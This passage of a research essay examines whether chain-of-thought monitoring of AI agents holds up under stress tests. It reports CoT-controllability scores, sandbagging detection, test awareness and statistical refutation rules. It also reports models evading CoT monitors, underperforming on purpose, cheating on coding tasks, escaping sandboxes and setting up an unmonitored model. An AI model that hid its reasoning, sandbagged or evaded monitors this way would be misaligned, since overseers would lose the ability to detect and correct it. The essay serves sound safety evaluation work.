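The evasion rate must exclude planted cases. If a monitor misses 9 of 300 genuine successes, its evasion rate is 3%. Adding 600 obvious planted cases, all of which it catches, would lower the rate to 1% and make a failing monitor appear to pass.

Finally, the company reports every run, including failures, refusals, crashes, runs with records too long for the monitor to read, and runs from any earlier test it abandoned. The report can give the number of runs of each kind at each level without revealing how the successful ones worked.

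### CoT-Control as a cheaper proxy

A full stress test takes too much work to repeat every week. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, describes CoT-Control, a test that takes much less work. It measures CoT controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what it writes in its CoT.

CoT-Control has more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the CoT, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The score is the share of CoTs that follow the instruction. The test is much easier to run because it needs neither a harmful task nor a monitor.

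The 13 models that OpenAI tested scored only 0.1% to 15.4% on following instructions in their CoT, although they followed the same kinds of instructions much more reliably in their answers. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* gives the example of an instruction to reason about a genetics problem without mentioning the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions of this type only 5% of the time. Models often noted in their CoT that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

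Larger models had more control over their CoTs, although the benefit of size tapered off in the two open-weight model families that OpenAI compared. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer or worked on harder problems. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score slightly. OpenAI also used a program to search for prompts that raised scores, but the improvements carried over poorly to new types of instruction.

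Some of this encouraging picture has already changed. In March, OpenAI reported that one small model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. By November, it had found that reinforcement learning can also increase control. According to 凤凰网, AISI found in December that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

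Following an instruction about the CoT is also very different from evading a monitor. A model can write in lowercase or avoid a particular word and still leave a plan for sabotage just as easy for a monitor to read. A model that scores badly on every formatting instruction might still be good at leaving out the one fact that would give it away. OpenAI acknowledges that an ideal test would use models with misaligned goals, and that CoT-Control could overestimate or underestimate a model's ability to evade a monitor.

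Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, examined how well this kind of score tracks monitorability. They compared twelve models on eight instructions. Six were to add something to the CoT or change its style, and two were to leave something out. They calculated correlations, which run from −1 to 1, to see whether the models that do well on one instruction also do well on another.

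| Instructions compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Adding or restyling, with each other | 0.61 |
| Leaving something out, with each other | 0.74 |
| Adding or restyling, with leaving something out | −0.29 |

Models that were good at adding and restyling tended to be easier to monitor and slightly worse at leaving things out. Models that were good at leaving things out were often harder to monitor. An average across these abilities could therefore fall even as omission, the more worrying one, improved. Van Deventer and colleagues recommend reporting omission results separately.

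They also found that models score low partly because they begin their reasoning with stock phrases, rather than because they are generally unable to control what follows. A small change in how a model begins its reasoning could therefore raise its score sharply.

OpenAI calls CoT-Control a canary, meaning an early warning, and said in March that it would report the results in its system cards from GPT-5.4 Thinking onwards. Early warning seems the right use for the test. A company could run it on every new version of its agent and bring forward the full stress test if the omission score rises. A low score shouldn't be a reason to postpone a stress test that is due.

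### Sandbagging

So far the protocol assumes that the agent does its best when asked. A model that sandbags can make necessity look true, and it can make legibility look true too by pretending to be bad at concealment. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* warns that sandbagging could lead to incorrect safety assessments and policy decisions.

More effort from testers won't necessarily solve the problem. Schulz thinks current models may already be able to sabotage every prompt-based stage of the adversarial test. They might also resist the final stage through what researchers call exploration hacking. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries, so a model could avoid the behaviour that the training is meant to reward.

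Fine-tuning on correct answers avoids this difficulty because the model doesn't have to find the answers itself. AISI's study tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging. One team prepared models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify the underperforming ones. Prompting didn't reliably bring out the hidden abilities, but fine-tuning did, even with a single correct demonstration. However, fine-tuning sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

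That is a serious weakness in a sandbagging detector but a minor one in a test of necessity, because the company needs to know how well the agent can do without a CoT, not whether an earlier low score came from deception or poor prompting. Schulz suggests fine-tuning a model on questions paired with the final answers it gave when using a CoT, with the CoT removed. If the model still can't learn to do the task without a CoT, this is evidence that it needs the written reasoning.

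This gives a company only limited reassurance. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a summary of the AISI study, says that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates. The study also used only benchmarks with clear correct answers, and open-ended work may be harder to audit. An eight-hour sabotage project is closer to open-ended work, and the company may have very few good solutions to train on. Schulz's view that current reasoning models can't hide their abilities from fine-tuning is a hypothesis.

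For legibility, Schulz proposes measuring how quickly a model learns to conceal its reasoning. Testers would train one copy of the model to do this in one subject and then in another. A model new to concealment should take much longer to learn it in the first subject than in the second, so similar times would suggest that the model already knew how. To prevent exploration hacking, testers would train the copy on examples of successful concealment instead of rewarding its own attempts. The method depends on skill at concealment carrying over between subjects, which nobody had tested when Schulz made the proposal.

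Companies can also search old test records. *White Box Control at UK AISI* describes a search of AISI's past runs across many models and tasks. It found no evidence of sandbagging, but in some cases models recognized that they were being tested. The search was for overt signs, so it couldn't rule out that a model had underperformed without mentioning it.

### Test awareness

A test can mislead even when the model plans no deception, because the model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that offered a dishonest shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same addition made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut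 in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's results from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the records, a judge concluded from the model's internal activity that awareness of being tested had influenced a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so readers don't know which way to adjust the other results or by how much.

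A company can estimate part of the effect by running the same tasks with and without an obvious sign that they are a test. If the agent evades the monitor more often without the sign, the company should use the result from those runs. If there is no difference, the agent may still have recognized the test both times. Tasks built from the company's own past work are probably harder to recognize as tests than artificial ones, but testers can't be sure that the agent didn't recognize them.

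The monitor may also behave differently when it detects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. If the monitor reads more carefully when a record looks like a test, the measured evasion rate will be too low.

### Why failures count for more

Sandbagging and test awareness mostly push results towards a pass, so a failed test is stronger evidence against the assumption than a passed test is for it. Suppose a company starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that its necessity clause is false, and its test gives the wrong answer 5% of the time when the agent cooperates. With a cooperative agent, a pass lowers the chance that the clause is false to 5%, and a failure raises it to 95%. If there is instead a 30% chance that the agent would sandbag well enough to pass when the clause is false,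 a pass lowers the chance only to 26%, while a failure still raises it to 93%.

Testers have good reason to count a failure even when the agent thought the situation was unreal. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident from a July 2026 cyber evaluation at AISI, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task through software they relied on. In later simulations of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

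A failed stress test can be wrong if the agent remembered a solution or the program that checks for success has a bug. Testers can investigate both possibilities by repeating the run on a new task and inspecting the result by hand. They have no equally direct way to find out whether an agent that passed was holding back.

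## Deciding whether the assumption has been refuted

A stress test of the legibility clause counts the successful harmful runs in which the agent used its CoT and the monitor failed to flag the run. The company has to decide before the test what each possible count would mean. The 300-run rule in the last section allowed only a pass or a fail, which forces a verdict even when there is too little evidence for one. A better rule has three outcomes: supported, undecided and refuted.

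### A rule with three verdicts

Suppose testers collect *n* = 500 independent runs, and the clause allows an evasion rate of *ε* = 1%. If the monitor's true rate were exactly 1%, it would miss five runs on average, and the chance of exactly *i* misses would be

$$\Pr[X = i] = \binom{n}{i}\,\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}.$$

Adding up these chances shows how surprising the observed count, *k*, would be for such a monitor. The verdict is

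$$\text{supported if } \Pr[X \le k] \le 0.05, \qquad \text{refuted if } \Pr[X \ge k] \le 0.05.$$

Each condition is a one-sided test at 95% confidence. A monitor with a true rate of 1% could easily produce a wide range of counts that fall between the two thresholds.

| Misses in 500 runs | Chance of a result this good or better | Chance of a result this bad or worse | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 100% | Supported |
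| 1 | 4.0% | 99.3% | Supported |
| 2 | 12.3% | 96.0% | Undecided |
| 9 | 96.9% | 6.7% | Undecided |
| 10 | 98.7% | 3.1% | Refuted |

So 0 or 1 misses support the clause, 2 to 9 leave it undecided, and 10 or more refute it.

When there are no misses, the rule of three simplifies the calculation. The highest evasion rate *p* compatible with *n* clean runs satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The limit is 0.6% for 500 clean runs and 1% for 300, which is where the earlier pass mark came from. Testers would need about 60,000 clean runs to support a limit of one in 20,000.

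A test with 500 runs will often end undecided. A monitor that really misses 0.5% of runs has a 29% chance of a supported verdict, and one that misses 2% has a 54% chance of being refuted. With 2,000 runs, support requires 12 or fewer misses and refutation requires 29 or more, and those two chances rise to 79% and 97%. The company can add runs after an undecided result if it planned to from the start and divided the 5% error allowance between the two stages. It can't treat an undecided result as a pass, because the safety case depends on the clause being true.

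The same rule applies to the necessity clause, with *s* in place of *ε*. If *s* is 10% and the agent tries 29 eight-hour projects without a CoT, zero successes support the clause, one to six leave it undecided, and seven or more refute it. The rule also applies to the false positive rate. A company that tunes its flagging threshold to give exactly 1% false alarms will nearly always get an undecided result on fresh runs, so it should aim for a lower rate.

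Published results can rest on very few runs. OpenAI tests whether a monitor can predict some property of the result, such as cheating, and reports a score for GPT-6 Astra only if at least three runs had the property. If there were only three and the monitor caught them all, the true evasion rate could still be as high as 63%.

### Why 500 runs can be worth far fewer

The rule assumes independent runs, but testers usually repeat each project several times. If the monitor misses one attempt at a project, it is more likely to miss the next. With *m* attempts per project and a correlation *ρ* between them, the runs are worth roughly

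$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten attempts at each of 50 projects, with a correlation of 0.2, are worth about 179. By the rule of three, even a perfect score would then leave evasion rates up to 1.7% possible, so the clause couldn't be supported at all.

Related runs weaken a refutation too. If all ten misses came from one project, testers would know that the monitor fails on 1 project in 50, but not whether such projects make up 0.5% of the distribution or 5%.

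Repeating the test also raises the number of misses needed to refute the assumption. A critic who runs the 500-run test 20 times on a monitor with a true miss rate of 1% has a 47% chance of getting ten or more misses in at least one of them. To keep the overall chance of a mistaken refutation below 5%, the critic would have to require at least 13 misses in a single test.

Picking out the worst task afterwards has a similar effect. Suppose the 500 runs cover 20 types of sabotage, with 25 runs each, and the monitor has a 1% chance of missing the sabotage in any run. It still has a 41% chance of missing at least two runs of some type, which would look like an evasion rate of 8% or more. Testers should treat that type as a possible weakness and retest it on new runs.

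They shouldn't dismiss it, though, because an agent trying to cause harm can choose the type of sabotage the monitor is worst at catching. If this is a realistic concern, the company should write a separate legibility clause for each type of sabotage and collect several hundred runs for each. The worst case also matters for prompts, because the clause covers every version of the agent within the elicitation budget. A single prompt that defeats the monitor therefore refutes the clause, as long as testers confirm the result on a batch they didn't use to find the prompt.

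Someone also has to check that each miss is real. OpenAI reviewed by hand one test in which an agent must get consent before certain actions, and found that most of the CoT-only monitor's misses were faults in the test. In some cases, the user had given approval in a later message that the monitor couldn't see. The company should review a sample of the catches in the same way, because correcting the misses alone can only lower the evasion rate.

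### What counts against each clause

The necessity claim is refuted if the agent completes too many new tasks of difficulty *h* or above without a CoT. The legibility claim is refuted if the monitor misses too many successful runs at the agreed false positive rate. The coverage claim can be refuted without statistics, by a single working route to a listed harm whose difficulty is below the threshold.

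Many refutations will show that the assumption is false for one set of parameters but leave a narrower version intact. This is familiar in cryptography, where a better factoring method may break a system that uses 1,000-bit numbers but leave the same system secure with 3,000-bit ones, so designers respond with longer keys. Similarly, if an agent starts completing eight-hour projects without a CoT, the company can raise the threshold to 16 hours and test the narrower assumption.

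But a company can't choose how much work a harm requires the way a designer can choose the length of a key. It can only add obstacles, such as removing access so that the agent would have to find another way in. Once every threshold high enough for necessity is too high for coverage, the argument fails for that harm whatever *h* the company chooses. A company that has to double *h* with each release should expect to reach that point.

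Some results look damaging but don't refute the assumption. The most common is unfaithful reasoning on easy questions. In one of OpenAI's tests, a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers to health questions, while the CoT contained a reason that looked independent of that opinion. This is a failure of transparency, but nobody claimed that Astra needed a CoT to be swayed by an opinion. A model that follows a strange instruction about its CoT doesn't refute necessity either, if it could answer the question without a CoT. An attempt that the monitor misses doesn't count towards *ε* if the attempt fails, and a CoT that people find hard to read doesn't refute legibility if the named monitor still flags the run.

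### What OpenAI found when it tested Astra

The monitorability section of the GPT-6 Astra system card is the most detailed public record we can apply these rules to. OpenAI first tested Astra with the suite from *Monitoring Monitorability*, in ordinary conditions with nothing to encourage concealment. GPT-5.6 Sol was the monitor for both models.

On average, Astra was harder than Sol to monitor from the CoT alone at most CoT lengths. It was also harder to monitor from the full record, but easier from actions alone. Astra's shorter CoTs account for most of the drop in the CoT scores, because they often omitted or understated the evidence. Among longer CoTs of equal length, the gap mostly disappeared in three test environments but remained in the patient-opinion test and a test of destructive actions.

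On a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its cheating as normal tidying of code into modules, while Sol was more likely to say it was getting around the constraint. OpenAI says this fits an increase in motivated reasoning, but doesn't regard it as proof of deliberate concealment.

Some of the improvement on actions alone was real, because in two tests Astra's final answers acknowledged more often that something in the prompt had influenced them. But on the consent test at medium reasoning effort, the improvement came mostly from two of Sol's runs that had confused the monitor, and had little to do with Astra.

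The adversarial tests produced much larger differences:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its CoT (OpenAI, CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its CoT (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| CoT-only monitor caught deliberate wrong answers on dangerous knowledge, when told to evade | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
| CoT-only monitor caught deliberately poor coding, when told to evade | Did not underperform | 0% |

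The results on following instructions show that a reassuring finding can become outdated within months. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggle to control their CoTs. By September, Astra could alternate uppercase and lowercase letters throughout a CoT while solving a physics problem. When told to think about anything except the history question it had been asked, it described a sunlit desk in its CoT and still answered correctly.

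The honeypot test compares Astra's behavior with and without an instruction to hide. OpenAI told Astra to attack the decoy in every condition. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, the CoT-only monitor caught every successful attack. Adding one sentence that told Astra about the monitor lowered the detection rate substantially, and explicitly telling Astra to evade the monitor lowered it further.

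The test on dangerous knowledge is large enough to apply the decision rule. OpenAI used 400 questions, and instructing Astra to underperform lowered its accuracy by about 16 percentage points, equivalent to at least 64 questions. With 64 independent runs, three misses are enough to refute an evasion rate of 1%, and a monitor that catches fewer than 11% would miss about 57. Even if the answers aren't independent, no plausible correction could change that verdict. But picking a wrong answer takes little reasoning, so the result refutes only a version of the assumption with no difficulty threshold and doesn't bear on eight-hour projects.

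OpenAI's explanation is that Astra needs to put its reasoning into words less and also tends to do so less. Control over the CoT rose markedly during Astra's reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or penalize the CoT's content. It found that the rise correlated with an increase in what Astra can do without a CoT, but it is still looking for the cause.

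In separate tests summarized in the card, AISI found that Astra's raw reasoning was generally understandable but was more compressed than Sol's and contained more unclear phrases. AISI also found early evidence that the reasoning becomes harder to read in the later turns of a long task. AISI didn't test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

### The wider trend in the UK institute's tests

Astra is one model from one developer, but Taylor and colleagues found monitorability weakening more generally in AISI's pre-release testing of frontier models. Besides the gains in silent ability and in leaving things out of the CoT, 凤凰网 reports that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored.

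AISI's sandbox experiments, in which a monitor saw only the agents' actions, had more mixed results. An unidentified newer model, code-named DERWENT, escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alert in 32% of its attempts, compared with 45% for Claude Mythos 5.2. DERWENT's rate was still more than twice that of any model AISI had tested before these two. According to 凤凰网, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

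That last finding is encouraging for monitoring in general, but it doesn't specifically support the CoT argument. It suggests that difficult misconduct leaves more for a monitor to see, which is roughly what defenders of the assumption hope, but this monitor found its evidence in the actions and never saw a CoT. A company could use the result to argue that complex attacks are conspicuous without claiming anything about what models need to write down. METR found no convincing link between length and detectability in a different and smaller set of tasks, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of sabotage.

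### Which versions have fallen

Whether the assumption has been refuted depends on the version, because the versions differ in difficulty and in what the monitor sees. In the table below, "fallen" means that at least one current model has produced results clearly outside the version's stated limit, though an older model may still satisfy it. "Standing" means that a relevant test has failed to refute the version, which is a weaker verdict than "supported" above. For the versions about necessity, the tolerated success rate is 10%.

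| Version of the assumption | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every harmful act requires a CoT | Fallen | Some of Astra's successful honeypot attacks had none |
| Tasks of ten minutes require a CoT | Fallen | Astra solves half of competition problems that take students 30 to 40 minutes |
| Tasks of an hour require a CoT | Fallen for some tasks | Astra's estimated horizon for spotting sabotage in a record is 2.6 hours |
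| Sabotage projects of eight hours or more require a CoT | Untested | Extrapolations of Astra's success rate range from 14% to 42% |
| A CoT-only monitor catches deliberate underperformance | Fallen | It caught fewer than 11% of Astra's wrong answers |
| A CoT-only monitor catches sabotage in a company's code | Fallen | Astra evaded it, most easily with step-by-step guidance |
| A full-record monitor catches hidden work that needs a CoT | Standing | It caught Astra's hidden mathematics every time |
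| A full-record monitor misses at most 1% of sabotage, with 1% false alarms | Untested | Evasion was close to zero, but OpenAI allowed many false alarms |
| An actions-only monitor catches escapes from a weak sandbox | Fallen | Mythos 5.2 evaded it in 45% of attempts |
| An actions-only monitor catches the most complex escapes | Standing | It caught nearly all of them |

Memorized problems could explain why the ten-minute version failed, but only if contamination accounts for most of Astra's result. The full-record monitor looks safer than it is, because OpenAI designed it to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. Its near-perfect record is therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor limited to 1% false alarms would work. It also missed a run in which Astra set up a model whose activity nobody monitored and described this as a permitted test alongside genuine benchmark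 work.

The example company depends on two rows: the eight-hour projects and the full-record monitor with few false alarms. Nobody has published an adequate test of either.

### Does monitoring still carry weight?

OpenAI released Astra despite these results. In its safety overview, OpenAI argues that the evasion came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety rules. OpenAI's production monitors also read actions, which would reveal many highly destructive acts even without a CoT.

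The system card warns that OpenAI may soon have less confidence in its monitors, but critics think it should already have much less. One disagreement is about how artificial the instructions were. In the honeypot test, Astra wrote less after learning only that a monitor was present. Future models may assume that a monitor is present without being told, since their training data will contain many discussions of how companies read CoTs.

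The claim of better alignment isn't fully independent of monitoring either. In the simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or the monitor may have caught half as much, and Astra's full-record scores had fallen. Weaker monitoring is a much less plausible explanation for a fall found by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo also found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples at the two high reasoning settings it reported, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

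The hidden mathematics is the strongest evidence for OpenAI's position, but the two camps interpret it differently. Astra couldn't do difficult secret mathematics without the monitor noticing, so OpenAI infers that evasion is largely limited to harms that don't require CoT. But the monitor had been told to look for irrelevant mathematics, and there is no innocent reason for mathematics to appear in an unrelated coding task. Sabotage might require only reasoning that looks like ordinary engineering.

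On this evidence, monitoring the full record still deserves considerable weight for detecting conspicuous acts such as attacking a server. It deserves very little for detecting deliberate underperformance, since OpenAI itself doubts that monitoring would reliably catch Astra doing this. How much weight it deserves for long, subtle sabotage is unclear, and the inference from mathematics is too weak to settle the question.

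### Where the experts disagree

Taylor et al. (2026) foresaw much of this in *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report from May, before Astra's release. The report draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit groups and universities, and identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. Its main conclusion is that today's oversight depends on properties that AI systems happen to have, such as reasoning in readable text, and that many of these are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. It describes the CoT as the most informative signal currently available, and actions as a minimum that isn't sufficient alone.

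The experts disagreed on four questions that matter for the assumption:

- Will architectures that reason in internal states take over from those that reason in text? If they do, necessity could hold for the internal states and fail for the CoT.
- How far will models develop concepts that people don't have, and how much will that matter? A monitor might read every word of a CoT and still misunderstand the plan, which would undermine legibility.
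- Is misbehaviour in a honeypot meaningful evidence? Anyone who thinks it isn't will give less weight to several of the "fallen" entries above.
- Will training a model to be easier to oversee carry over to real use? A model could learn to appear open during training only.

More stress tests like those described here could narrow the third disagreement by comparing results with and without signs of a test. They can't settle the first, which depends on what companies decide to build.

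### What a refutation should change

When a clause is refuted, the company should immediately stop citing it for the harms it covered. If necessity fails at the eight-hour threshold but the harm would plausibly take weeks, a narrower claim with a higher threshold may be enough, once it has passed a separate test on new tasks. If legibility fails, the company can improve the monitor and start again with a new assumption. If coverage fails, the company needs a separate defence against the shorter route to the harm.

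Sometimes no narrower claim can replace the refuted one. The company then has to withdraw the part of its safety case that relied on the CoT. If that part justified giving the agent some kind of access, the company should remove the access until it has another justification. Leaving the access in place while researchers look for a better argument would make the test pointless.

Other safeguards can partly fill the gap. A company can monitor actions, require human approval or isolate the agent from valuable systems. OpenAI is also considering monitors that read a model's internal activity, and confessions, in which a model reports its own misconduct. Taylor considers the more advanced methods for reading internal activity too immature for most safety-critical uses, although companies have begun to deploy simple ones.

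If the assumption is refuted for one model, other models may share the weakness. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training method. A customer could use that evidence to judge whether a failure in one company's model is likely to recur in another's.

The most ambitious response is to train the model to write more informative CoTs. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, do this without labelled examples of misbehaviour or feedback from a monitor. For each prompt, they sample several pairs of a CoT and an output. Let *P*ᵢ be the probability that the model assigns to output *i* after its own CoT, and let *Q*ᵢ be the average of the probabilities it assigns to the same output after each of the CoTs sampled for that prompt.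 The reward for CoT *i* is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{\ell_i}\,\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the length of the output. A CoT gets a high reward if its output is much more likely after it than after the other CoTs for the same prompt. A generic CoT that could precede any answer gets almost no reward. The method focuses on the less informative CoTs so that the model can't raise its average by improving those that are already informative.

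A model could develop a private code that links CoTs to outputs. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalizing the model for changing which outputs follow a given CoT, but not for writing different CoTs.

In one experiment, they trained an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, to write shorter CoTs, which made them less complete. Their method then recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on a set of science questions while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On two other benchmarks, it recovered 42.4% and 23.6% of the lost monitorability. A language model scored monitorability by rating how complete and readable each CoT was.

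A harder case was a small model trained to cheat on coding tasks while hiding this from a CoT monitor:

| | Before | After, without the penalty | After, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheated | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Solutions that genuinely worked | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| False positive rate | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

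With the penalty, the share of all solutions that cheated unnoticed fell from about 85% to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. When it did cheat, the monitor still missed 62.6% of cases, so this model would fail a legibility clause that capped the evasion rate at 1%, or even at 50%.

Other attempts have had mixed success. Research listed by MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, found that directly rewarding monitorability didn't reliably improve it, while penalizing the monitor's accuracy made monitoring worse. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tried three training methods that generally improved monitorability, but its two measures sometimes led to different conclusions about the same task. A company would therefore need to choose its measure before training and keep the final stress test separate from anything used to guide training.

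Even successful training of this kind can repair only part of the assumption. It makes a model more inclined to write informative CoTs, which could restore legibility, but it doesn't remove the model's ability to do the task without one. A company whose necessity clause has been refuted would therefore be relying again on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning.

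## Who should maintain the tests

A refutation is costly for the company that relied on the assumption, which therefore has a reason to prefer tests that find nothing. Even honest tests stop finding anything as models improve, unless someone keeps up with the following jobs:

- writing new and harder tasks
- keeping the tasks and their solutions secret
- updating the reference monitor, a shared monitor for comparing agents from different companies
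- retesting each new model
- publishing the results
- declaring when a result refutes a clause

Cryptographers have had a public test of factoring for decades, and it needs almost none of this work.

### The RSA factoring challenges

The challenge numbers that Naor took as a model come in increasing sizes, and for six years the largest one factored was 829 bits long. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the record was then broken twice in 16 days. According to *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo), Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored a 260-digit number of about 862 bits in September 2026. Stephen Weis of Anthropic then used Claude to factor an 896-bit number.

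*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the challenge number and its two 135-digit factors. Anyone can multiply the factors and compare the product with the challenge number. The factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, and the challenge number also ends in 391. A computer can check all 270 digits almost instantly, so nobody has to trust Weis, Anthropic or Claude.

The increasing sizes also show how much safety margin is left. Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026) reports that the 896-bit record took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU is the type of chip that runs most AI models). *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the records, attributes this year's progress to faster engineering rather than new mathematics. It estimates that a 2048-bit number, the standard size, is about 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit one. At Weis's rate, that would take about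 a trillion GPU-years.

The public would have learned nothing from the list in September if it had contained only a 2048-bit number. CoT tests could likewise cover a range of difficulty, with projects of 15 minutes, one hour, four hours and so on up to the eight-hour threshold. A company would then see its agent's ability to work without CoT approaching the threshold before it got there.

The official RSA contest is over, but people still use its numbers, because a list of numbers needs no organizer.

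### Why CoT tests need more upkeep

Weis needed only a number from the challenge's organizers, but someone testing necessity has to run the agent without a CoT. Testing legibility requires the original CoT rather than a summary, and fine-tuning the agent requires even more access. For most leading models, only the developer can grant this access, and it can refuse. Anyone can test a model with public weights, but the result may not apply to the models that companies trust with their most sensitive work.

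CoT tasks can also leak. If a sabotage project and its solution appear online, a later model may complete the project from memory, whereas knowing the factors of one RSA number doesn't help with factoring the next. Ward and colleagues therefore share the Think Fast datasets only on request. This protects the datasets only partly, because a tester who runs a secret task on a developer's servers reveals it to the developer and has to trust the developer not to train on it.

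OpenAI made a different choice with its monitorability suite. Guan and colleagues published most of the datasets, partly so that other developers could start reporting their own models' monitorability. But three of the tests are public only in part, so outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's full results. Testers also can't rule out that later models have trained on the published datasets.

Finally, CoT tasks need to be replaced over time. Anyone can make a harder factoring challenge in seconds by choosing longer primes, but people have to write each eight-hour project by hand. If each of the 29 projects in the earlier example takes two weeks to write and check, replacing them every six months would occupy more than two people full time.

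Artificial tasks avoid most of these problems. A program can generate new card-shuffling lists of any length, so researchers can publish the program without giving away future answers. A public series of such tasks, run on models with public weights, would be the closest equivalent to the RSA challenges. It would show whether models are getting better at silent serial reasoning, though not whether an agent could sabotage a codebase.

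The reference monitor has to improve while its scores stay comparable. Suppose the old monitor missed 4% of successful sabotage by last year's agent. The new monitor misses 2% when testers run it on the same records, and 3% of successful sabotage by this year's agent. This year's agent is harder to monitor, even though the reported miss rate fell from 4% to 3%. Testers should therefore keep the old records and score them again with each new monitor. A monitor with public weights is the safest choice, since a company can withdraw a model that only it can run.

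### Access and independence

Developers are best placed to retest each model. They have full access, they know when they have changed something, and they can test models that outsiders haven't seen. Guan and colleagues promise that OpenAI will report monitorability results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models, and OpenAI has added results to older cards going back to o3. But the promise holds only while CoT monitorability remains an important part of the company's safety strategy, so the reports could stop just when monitorability becomes too poor to rely on.

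OpenAI also has a stake in the result. Its November research on what affects monitorability calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, a refuted clause could stop a training run, and the people declaring the refutation would work for the company that wanted the run to continue.

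Government institutes have less of a stake. AISI calls monitorability a priority research area, and its researchers have tracked it in pre-release tests since May 2026. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on goodwill to get access. An institute that announces an unwelcome refutation could lose the access it needs for the next test. They also credit AISI with attracting top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, so skill is less of an obstacle than access.

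Government testing carries its own risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in one of its tests acted against real people. It resumed most testing around the start of October, with real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. Anyone who runs a sabotage stress test would need similar precautions.

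Independent evaluators can sometimes negotiate much deeper access. According to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks in the summer of 2026 stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. They had access to its code, monitor prompts and staff, and wrote a 61-page internal report for the company.

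In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's part comes closest to testing legibility. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them aligned or under control. One of their four questions is whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception.

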